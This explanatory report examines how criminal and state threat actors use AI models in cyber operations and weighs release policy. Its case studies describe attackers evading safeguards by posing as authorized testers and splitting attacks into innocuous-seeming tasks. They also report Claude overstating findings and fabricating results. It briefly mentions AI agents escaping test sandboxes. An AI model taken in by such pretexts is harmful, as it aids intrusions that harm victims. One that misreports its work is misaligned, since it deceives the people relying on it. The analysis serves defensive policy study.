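# How threat actors use AI models in cyber operations, and whether this should limit model release

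## Threat actors, AI models and the ways a model can be released

Criminal groups, intelligence services and lone hackers use AI models to help them break into computers. They mostly use large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write malicious software, explain flaws in programs, draft deceptive emails and sort stolen files. Whether to limit who gets a model that is good at security work, and when, is a policy question. The answer depends on what attackers do with the models and how much the models help them, but also on how much a limit would hinder the people who use the same models to defend networks.

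Much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in what it shows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report on the misuse of products they sell, and Microsoft and Google sell protection against the attacks they describe. Alarming reports can help these companies advertise a model's power or a security product's usefulness, and reassuring reports can help them avoid regulation.

Threat actors' use of AI models is a separate subject from companies' control of their own AI systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from the closed environments ("sandboxes") in which companies were testing them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, gives these incidents as background to OpenAI's next security model. No threat actor was behind the escapes, which bear on whether a company can control its own system. OpenAI's *Democratic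 governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise lists malicious actors and AI systems that overstep their boundaries as distinct risks.

### Who attacks, and why

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts hostile cyber operations. State services mostly spy, though some commit sabotage or steal money. Criminal groups want money, often through ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Political hackers want to embarrass or disrupt an opponent. A lone hacker may have any of these motives or may just want to see whether an attack is possible. Microsoft reported in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that it tracked more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state actors and 50 ransomware groups.

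An attacker's skill matters at least as much as their motive in decisions about model release. In *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Hamin and Scott (2024) ask whether AI makes skilled attackers better at each part of an attack, and whether it enables people who could not do that part before. Better tools for a skilled state service endanger well-guarded systems, while an influx of mediocre hackers mainly endangers the many organizations that leave known weaknesses unfixed. Hamin and Scott doubt that those organizations would defend themselves well.

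### One intrusion, stage by stage

In a hypothetical attack, a ransomware gang picks a freight company with 400 employees. The gang begins with reconnaissance, collecting staff names, email addresses and whatever it can learn about the company's software and internet-facing machines. A model can read many public pages in any major language and produce a short list of the people who approve invoices.

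Next the gang needs a way in. It can trick an employee into giving up a password, and a model can draft a fluent message in the employee's own language. Or it can exploit a flaw in the freight company's remote-access software. If the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and there is no patch to install. If the flaw is public but the freight company has not installed the patch, it is an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. N-days take less skill to exploit, because the announcement and the patch both show an attacker where to look. Finding a zero-day used to require a rare expert, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, places Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview close to the most skilled human researchers at this work.

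Once inside, the gang controls only one ordinary employee's machine, so it tries to gain an administrator's rights and to move to other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement. A model can read configuration files and logs, suggest which machine to try next and explain why an attempt failed. It can later help the gang find contracts and payroll records among thousands of copied files and draft the ransom demand. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*, a second-hand summary of a Microsoft report, lists similar uses in the later stages and adds that human operators still make the key decisions. Throughout the attack, the gang also tries to avoid detection, for instance by having a model rewrite its malware so that security software no longer recognizes it. A spying service would follow much the same route but skip the ransom demand and stay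 hidden for as long as it could.

This usual sequence, from scouting to theft or damage, makes up the attack stages, also called the kill chain. Security analysts describe it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that gives attackers' tactics and techniques standard names and numbers. A tactic is a goal, such as lateral movement, and a technique is a way of reaching it. Writing malware, for example, is T1587.001. The numbering lets two companies establish that they saw the same behavior without exchanging files. ATT&CK has 14 tactics, which Hamin and Scott group into five phases, while *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides an attack into seven steps.

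Guru and colleagues report growing numbers of AI-assisted attackers and point out that ATT&CK has no number for a model that links techniques together by itself. With an ordinary chat window, a member of the gang has to try each answer on the target network and report the result back to the model. An agent framework removes that work. It is software around a model that lets the model use tools, keep notes and carry out many steps without a human typing each one. The techniques may not change, so the list of ATT&CK numbers can be identical for an attacker who asked a model for advice and one who handed it the operation.

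Agent frameworks usually reach a model through an API key, a secret code that lets software use the model and bills the key's owner. Someone who steals a key can use the model for free, and the developer sees the activity under the wrong customer's name. The developer sees only its telemetry, the records it keeps of how people use its service, including prompts and account details. The freight company's investigators start instead from artifacts, traces such as files, logs and pieces of code, and infer from them what happened. Sometimes they also make an attribution, a judgment of who was behind the operation, with a stated level of confidence.

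Neither side sees everything, partly because attackers mix their tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in one operation. A developer may therefore have a record of a translated e-mail but not of the break-in that followed.

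### Why the same skill serves repair and attack

Security skill is dual-use because security teams and attackers look for the same flaws, whether to fix them or to exploit them. The overlap extends well beyond finding flaws. For example, a defender who has installed a patch may want a working demonstration of the attack to check that it now fails, and that demonstration would also work against anyone who has not patched.

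OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how one company tries to decide which requests to allow within this overlap. OpenAI compared responses to a request for a demonstration of how to exploit a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a check for affected software versions. The same model built the demonstration for a user whom OpenAI had vetted as a defender, but refused to try the attack on a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger checks, did that. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so the three responses differed largely because of what OpenAI knew about the user.

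That knowledge is hard to get from the request alone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that even a developer who monitors a closed model may be unable to tell lawful searches for flaws from hostile ones. Companies have responded by considering who the user is as well as what they ask. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI was shifting from restricting what its models do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

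### From internal use to open weights

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed release a false dichotomy, though public argument often frames release that way. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems with every component public. Five options matter most for cyber misuse, and they differ in who can use the model, what the developer blocks and whether the developer can reverse the decision later. "Safeguards" here means trained refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and account bans.

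| Release option | Who can use the model | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Yes, unless someone steals the model's files |
| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Yes, one user at a time if need be |
| General release with safeguards | Anyone with an account, except for what the safeguards block | Yes, by tightening safeguards, banning accounts or withdrawing the model |
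| General release with few safeguards | Anyone with an account, for almost any purpose | Yes in principle, but a developer that monitors little will rarely know when to act |
| Open weights | Anyone with hardware that can run the model | No |

The large American developers now use several of these options at once. Anthropic writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models block most cyber work, but that qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. OpenAI began more narrowly with GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, offering it at first to a small number of approved customers because it could be used in attacks, Shao reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026). In both cases, the developer decides who qualifies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators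 decide instead.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download and run. The developer can't monitor how people use these copies. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of release irreversible. The developer can stop offering the download, but users keep their copies and can pass them on. They can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests. The largest models still need more computing power than most people own, which limits who can run them.

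Other ways of releasing a model can't be fully reversed either. Closing an account does not delete the malware its owner has already made. A release planned in stages also may not happen in the planned order. Solaiman recounts how the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its maker opened a hosted version as a first stage.

Staged release means giving successively wider groups access to a model, with checks between the steps. In security, its main purpose is to give defenders time to use a capability before attackers can obtain an equivalent one. OpenAI, which sells such models to defenders, describes a "defender's window" that will close once advanced offensive capabilities are widely available. The length of this window depends on rival developers and open-weight models, which the first developer does not control.

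### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than with the other tools available. It is easy to show that an attacker used a model, but this is little evidence of uplift, because the attacker might have done as well with a search engine and a free hacking tool. Marginal risk is the risk to society as a whole that a model adds, compared with the tools attackers already have.

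Some invented numbers make the point. A gang e-mails 1,000 companies a month and gets into 10 of them. With a new model it writes better messages and gets into 16, so the uplift over working without AI is six break-ins a month. But suppose a free open-weight model would already have brought the gang to 14. The new model then adds only two, and it is the two that count in deciding whether to release it. Written out,

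marginal risk of a release = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it,

where the second term has to include everything attackers can get elsewhere.

Estimates of the risk AI adds depend on the baseline, and researchers choose different ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI, and estimates how much the risk changes when every threat actor in a scenario uses it fully. It covers five scenarios, from phishing to ransomware against a small business. Such an estimate measures what AI as a whole contributes to crime, but it isn't enough to decide whether to withhold one model, because attackers without access to that model would use another.

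A model's help at one stage of an attack does not necessarily lead to harm at the end. For example, a model may write a flawless deceptive e-mail that a mail filter stops as readily as a clumsy one written by a person. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask anyone claiming a risk from open models to work through six steps: name the threat and the attacker, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defenses could counter that added risk, and state the uncertainties. They judged the analysis incomplete in six of the seven studies they examined.

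"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its six-step risk assessment to automated searches for software flaws and found in early 2024 that the marginal risk from open models was low. Automated tools for finding flaws had existed for years, and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which have an interest in open models, but the paper openly stated its assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so the risk needs to be reassessed, though the six steps are still useful for doing so. The paper also warned that marginal risk alone cannot decide whether to release a model, because it leaves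 out the benefits of release and the downsides of holding the model back.

### Two early cases

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that was weak by later standards. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to publish only a small version in February to fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The delay may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little to prevent, and the lack of strong evidence is consistent with both.

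Five years later, on February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five state-linked groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used OpenAI's services to translate, look up public information, fix code and draft likely phishing messages. OpenAI closed the accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental" help beyond publicly available tools without AI. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find its product harmless, but Microsoft, which was promoting its own AI security tools in the same announcement, also reported no particularly novel attacks. The search started from infrastructure that Microsoft already linked to known threat actors, so it would have missed any group that neither company was watching.

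## What AI companies report about attackers on their own services

Since 2024, some AI companies have used their telemetry to publish reports on attackers they found among their users. These reports can trace a threat actor's use of a model almost step by step. Outsiders can rarely check them, because the companies keep the prompts, the account details and most of the evidence for attribution private.

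### From a flag to a published case

An investigation may start when a classifier, a filter that scores conversations for signs of misuse, flags a conversation for analysts to review. Attackers ask for translations, websites and code fixes, as ordinary users do, so one suspicious request is seldom conclusive. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it studies patterns in an actor's behavior rather than isolated exchanges. Leads also come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a large number of accounts that North Korean workers used to win and keep remote jobs by fraud. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more by exchanging intelligence privately.

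Analysts then work out which accounts belong together, what their owners wanted and who the owners might be. To identify the owners, they compare language, working hours and choice of targets with what security firms have published about known groups. Some attributions have stronger evidence than others. OpenAI connected one set of Chinese-language accounts to known phishing campaigns partly because an e-mail address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Activity from a set of Korean-language accounts resembled that of North Korean hackers described by the security firm Trellix, but OpenAI stated that it could not independently attribute the accounts to them.

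The company closes the accounts and often builds a new classifier from what it learned. It may also pass technical details to other companies, authorities and victims. It then publishes some of the cases. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic presents the "most notable and novel" activity it had found and warns that the cases are not typical misuse. Cases chosen this way can show that a kind of attack happens, but not how common it is. Measuring that requires a count, such as the study of 832 banned accounts. Companies could also choose cases that suit their commercial interests, because nobody outside can see what they left out.

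### GTG-2002: one extortionist and at least 17 organizations

Two cases from 2025 set the pattern for later reports. In one, a criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs on a user's computer, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic calls this actor GTG-2002, using the prefix it gives all threat actors, which stands for Generative Threat Group. It reported in August 2025 that this one criminal had potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

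The operator used Claude Code at nearly every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, helped the operator collect passwords and find the important machines in a network, and disguised malicious programs to evade security software. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The operator threatened to publish the stolen data, but did not lock anyone's files as a ransomware gang would.

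The operator had also written a file of standing instructions, which gave Claude the same background in every session. In it, the operator falsely claimed to be testing networks under official support contracts, and listed preferred attack methods and an order of priority for targets. The AI company can see such a file, which a victim's investigators probably never would.

Other parts of the account are less solid. The report qualifies its count of 17 organizations with the word "potentially". Its summary puts some ransom demands above $500,000, but the detailed description gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000, and the report doesn't say whether anyone paid. The sample documents, including the instruction file and a ransom note, are labeled "simulated". They are Anthropic's reconstructions, so they are useful as illustrations but not as evidence that a skeptic could examine.

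Anthropic also changed how it described the operator's role. In August it wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case, to emphasize how much less they were involved in a newer campaign. Both descriptions can be true, since a person can direct an operation and still leave many choices to a model. But they make it hard to compare cases by how "autonomous" Anthropic calls them.

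### GTG-1002 and the dispute over its evidence

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the newer campaign, GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

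The operators had built an agent framework around Claude Code. It split an attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and gave them to several instances of Claude at once. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

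Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, faster than anyone could type. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude moved from scouting to exploiting a flaw, before it used stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and before the final theft of data.

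Two worked examples in the report suggest what the percentage might mean. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was roughly 1 to 14 percent. But time is a poor measure of who ran the operation, because the person's few minutes included the decision to attack, and the examples leave out the time it took to build the framework. Anthropic does not define the unit behind its 80 to 90 percent figure or publish the counts. The figure supports the claim that Claude did most of the routine labor, but not that the campaign would have run without skilled people.

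Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The same errors make the logs harder to interpret afterward, because a model may report breaking into a server when it did not.

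Security researchers complained soon after publication that the report gave them too little to check. Intrusion reports usually include indicators of compromise, which are network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that other organizations can search for in their own systems. Anthropic published none, named no victims, reproduced none of the operators' prompts and described the hacking tools only by category. It also did not explain why it believed a state was behind the campaign. An outside analyst could not look for the same intruders elsewhere, match them to a known group or recalculate the share of work done by AI.

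Anthropic had some reason to withhold details, since victims may not want publicity. It also says it gave information to authorities, industry partners and affected organizations where appropriate, so some people outside the company may have been able to check parts of the story, though they have not done so in public. Anthropic calls the operation "highly sophisticated", which is hard to reconcile with its report that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools and got into only a few of their targets. The skill seems to have been in connecting the tools to the model.

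Anthropic's admission that Claude fabricated results deserves more weight than its praise of Claude's abilities, because the company had little to gain from the admission. The most reliable claims in the account are that a campaign took place and that Claude did much of the work. Readers must trust the company almost entirely on the percentage of the work Claude did and on who was behind the campaign.

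Anthropic published more technical evidence in September 2026, though about different attackers. Its report gives network addresses or other indicators for four of its five main intrusion cases, all except GTG-10007. Anthropic added no new technical evidence about GTG-1002. It described that campaign as the origin of a way of working that had since spread to other attackers, and now called the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored activity.

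### Five attackers in the September 2026 report

The newer cases involve spies, extortionists and a political hacker, who divided the work between themselves and the models in different ways. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to September 10 and describes the cyber cases as cheaper attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

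| Case | Actor | What people did | Targets and victims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | Chose the targets and refined the automated workflows | More than 20 organizations targeted | Mail from at least eight organizations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Set general goals and demanded payment | No total; one breach reached about 200 client organizations | Large thefts, including more than a terabyte from one technology provider |
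| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group in Hunan, including two students | Built the workflows and stepped in during some intrusions | About 50 organizations targeted | Data from an education company and a government agency, access to a retailer, possible zero-days |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal actor | Set the scope for each target | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days, after earlier hotel and finance targets | Stolen API keys, but no access to a pre-release Claude model |
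| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | Chose targets and directed groups of agents | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, and a site exposing people by name |

The numbers of targets are not directly comparable, because an organization may count as a target if an attacker put it on a list, scanned it or broke into it. Anthropic gives both a total and an exact number of successes only for GTG-50029, which succeeded against one in three targets. For GTG-1002 the year before, it reported a handful of successes out of roughly 30 targets. The difference is weak evidence of progress in the models, since the hacktivist behind GTG-50029 attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks, which may well have had weaker defenses than the large technology companies and banks among GTG-1002's targets.

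The GTG-20006 case shows most clearly how automation could help attackers stay ahead of defenders. Anthropic writes that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The actor had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents altered, rebuilt and retested the malware until it was no longer detected. In the past, a new detection could slow a spying campaign while its programmers made changes. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", make those changes faster than defenders can respond. But it does not report how long the rebuilt malware stayed hidden on victims' machines, which is needed to judge how much defenders lost.

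The spies broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to their own servers, where they tried to infect the guests' devices. They were mainly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026. Its account is outside evidence for the intrusions but does not confirm what Claude contributed.

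The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who stole data and threatened to leak it, were notable for their speed. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its clients. The same attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a separate intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. These operators often did not understand the networks they were in, and they gave the model a goal and left it to work out the details.

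The people behind GTG-10007 were more knowledgeable. Anthropic describes a group in which two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, although The Next Web attributes the operation to two students. One of the undergraduates had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. The group ran agents around the clock to examine security products and network equipment, suggest possible flaws and test attacks on lab copies. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in its own lab, but Anthropic does not say how many of them worked against a real target. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not claim that a government ordered it.

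GTG-50029 was a lone hacktivist who used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The attack worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records, some with people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist then built a search engine that combined stolen files with tens of millions of rows of older leaked data. It let any visitor look up people affiliated with the political movement the hacktivist opposed.

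Despite such examples, Anthropic stresses that the attacks were of familiar types, involving stolen passwords, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing, and writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The WordPress flaw and the possible zero-days don't necessarily contradict this, because a familiar type of attack can exploit a new flaw. But such an attack can still succeed against a defender who has installed every patch, since patches don't protect against zero-days.

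The other caveat is that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Some of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step, so more automation did not always mean more harm. Anthropic argues that automation mainly lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible gain about the same. If so, criminals can profit from attacking organizations that once would have brought in too little to justify the effort.

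### Stolen keys

The hacktivist ran the whole month-long campaign on other people's API keys. A purpose-built scanner searched public software packages for keys their owners had exposed by mistake, and the hacktivist switched among the working ones, so that the malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates also found AI keys in the networks they broke into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

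Anthropic notes that criminals also trade stolen keys. Thieves sell keys and login sessions to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to well-known models. The resellers use each key until it stops working, then switch to another.

A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to another company's model. The software that customers installed also stole their real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. An investigator who found one of these customers' computers might wrongly conclude that the customer had used Claude.

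Before targeting the AI industry, the threat actor GTG-50020 broke into hotel-booking and financial companies, and in one case tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. It then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the API keys it held for several model providers. The actor used the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor and other targets, and later tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

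Anthropic emphasizes that the thieves took the keys from its customers and never broke into Anthropic's own systems. That distinction matters more to the company's reputation than to the victims of the attacks that followed. The case also points to a weakness in vetted access, because a developer can check a customer carefully and still serve whoever steals that customer's key. Anthropic reports that some groups already look for ways into restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs.

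### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI's reports from 2025 describe more modest help. *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used OpenAI's models to refine Windows malware and fix errors in code. In October, OpenAI described three more groups, which worked in Russian, Korean and Chinese. Its models refused openly malicious requests, so the Russian-speaking group asked for pieces of code that could have an innocent use and probably put them together elsewhere. The Chinese-speaking group wanted phishing messages and help with malware. Its members could discuss encryption in detail but protected their own traffic with a simple fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in the signatures of their phishing e-mails.

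OpenAI reported "no evidence of new tactics" and concluded that its models had given these actors no capabilities beyond those available from public sources. The Chinese-speaking group mainly gained "incremental efficiency". Two months earlier, Anthropic had written that people with few technical skills were using AI for work that would previously have taken years of training, such as developing ransomware.

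The two companies partly measured different things. OpenAI asked whether AI let attackers do anything they couldn't already do with public resources. Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers the speed, scale and depth of an operation. If AI let an attacker use an old method to break into fifty companies in the time it once took to break into five, that would be a large gain by Anthropic's definition but none by OpenAI's. Both companies found attackers using familiar methods.

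The attackers in these cases also used the products differently. In OpenAI's Russian-language case, the model wrote and corrected code but did not run any of the actor's tools, while in GTG-2002 and GTG-1002, Claude operated inside the victims' networks. This could reflect a real difference in how criminals used the two services in 2025, what each company managed to detect, or what each chose to publish. OpenAI gains from reassuring the public, while Anthropic benefits from a reputation for vigilance and urges security teams to use AI for defense, a market where it sells its own models.

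A decision about releasing a model requires an estimate of its marginal risk, which neither company's comparison quite provides. OpenAI's comparison with public resources comes closer, but it is little help in assessing an attacker who can already carry out an attack and wants to repeat it a hundred times. Anthropic considers speed and scale, but its baseline is a judgment about how many skilled people such a campaign would have needed a year earlier. No one ran the same campaign without AI, or with a free open-weight model. Some of the actors also used agent frameworks that anyone can download, which makes it harder to separate Claude's contribution from that of the software around it.

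OpenAI did not expect its reassuring findings to hold for long. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach "high" cyber capability, the second-highest level on its own scale. GPT-5 had scored 27 percent on a set of practice hacking problems in August, and by November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent. The October finding covered what certain users had already done, not what later models might allow.

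OpenAI's 2026 threat reports do little to update the comparison, because they mostly deal with other kinds of abuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams, influence operations and attempts to approach American officials and policy analysts. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes Chinese accounts that posted about American technology policy. In August, OpenAI reported on scams run from the Cambodian town of Poipet (covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*) and on a Russian campaign to promote a supposed research institute (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

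OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of September, described an attempt to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which could help a rival copy the model. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, again covered Russian and Iranian propaganda. The Russian operation set up a fake research organization in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

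None of these is a counterpart to Anthropic's intrusion cases, and there is none among the nine posts from August 4 to September 30 in *Security*, OpenAI's list of security news. Attackers may still have been using ChatGPT to break into networks. OpenAI may have found such users and closed their accounts without publishing, shared the cases privately, or missed them. The public evidence on AI-assisted intrusions in 2026 therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's account of its own users.

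### What the records reveal and what they miss

Telemetry is most useful for showing what an attacker wanted and tried, including attempts that failed. Prompts record goals, instructions and changes of plan, often in the attacker's own words. GTG-50020's search for an unreleased model left no breach at Anthropic to investigate, but the actor had stated the aim, and the company could follow successive attempts. A company may also see an operation early, while the attacker is still building tools or choosing targets, and close the accounts before a victim has anything to report.

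The order and timing of requests also show which steps an attacker gave to the model, where a person intervened and how long each part took. Few other sources are as useful for studying how people and models divide the work, although the companies summarize these records more often than they publish them.

AI companies see less of an attacker's activity when the attacker also uses other tools. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that investigators get "just a glimpse" of actors who use several models. For instance, the Chinese-speaking group in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with the Chinese model DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not tell whether the group did so.

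An operation can also continue out of the company's sight after a model refuses to help. In a case from February 2026, OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan an influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without the model's help only because the user later came back and asked it to edit status reports.

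AI companies also can't see what attackers do on their own machines. The Next Web describes a surveillance platform that a consultant in Mali built with Claude's help. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the consultant's account.

Published cases include only the attackers a company noticed, who may have been clumsier or more active than the rest. Attackers are harder to detect when they split their work into harmless-looking requests, invent a cover story or use a stolen key. Without knowing how many went undetected, readers can't tell whether a longer list of cases reflects more misuse or better detection.

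AI companies' reports are often weakest on what happened to the victims. When an AI agent works directly inside a network, the company may see stolen data pass through the model. Otherwise it may have only the attacker's claims. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, and Anthropic reports this as a claim. In a romance-scam case, OpenAI found messages suggesting that the scammers were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify either figure. Anthropic gives the sums that the attackers demanded in the GTG-2002 and GTG-50020 cases, but doesn't say whether anyone paid.

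## Counts of banned accounts and of published incidents

Two large public counts of attackers' use of AI appeared in 2026. Anthropic analyzed accounts it had banned, and Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, collected published reports of attacks. Both counts suggest that attackers are handing more of the work to AI, but they include only activity that somebody noticed.

### The 832 banned accounts

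In June 2026 Guru and colleagues published Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers chose them from a larger group banned for such activity that year because they knew enough about each user's activity to match it to MITRE ATT&CK. This choice probably favored busy accounts over ones that Anthropic closed after a few requests.

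Anthropic summarized the activity of each account, extracted the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK's numbered entries. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. There are about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so an observation seems to mean roughly that one user sought help with one technique. The user may never have tried it on a victim, so the number of observations is not a count of attacks.

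Most users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 percent) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65 percent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one system to others in a victim's network. Some techniques common in real intrusions, such as attacks on a company's cloud systems, were also uncommon among these accounts. Attackers may not have trusted a model inside a victim's network, Claude may have refused to help them there, or they may have done that work with other tools.

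Anthropic's shorter account of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), emphasizes a move toward work inside compromised networks. Between the first and second halves of the year, use of Claude for account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a victim's system) rose 8.9 percent, and use for phishing fell 8.6 percent. The full analysis more cautiously calls this a "subtle directional shift". The most common techniques changed little, and the median number used per account stayed at 16.

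### A score that adds

Anthropic also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the user wanted, and the observed or potential impact. Anthropic then sorted the accounts into low, medium, high and critical risk.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Anthropic instead adds the components of its score. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that a user gets 0.9 out of 1 for threat profile and 0.8 for the model's contribution, because Claude helped build working malware. Anthropic knows of no victim, so the impact is 0. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0, the lowest possible score. Adding gives 1.7 out of 3, or about 57 out of 100.

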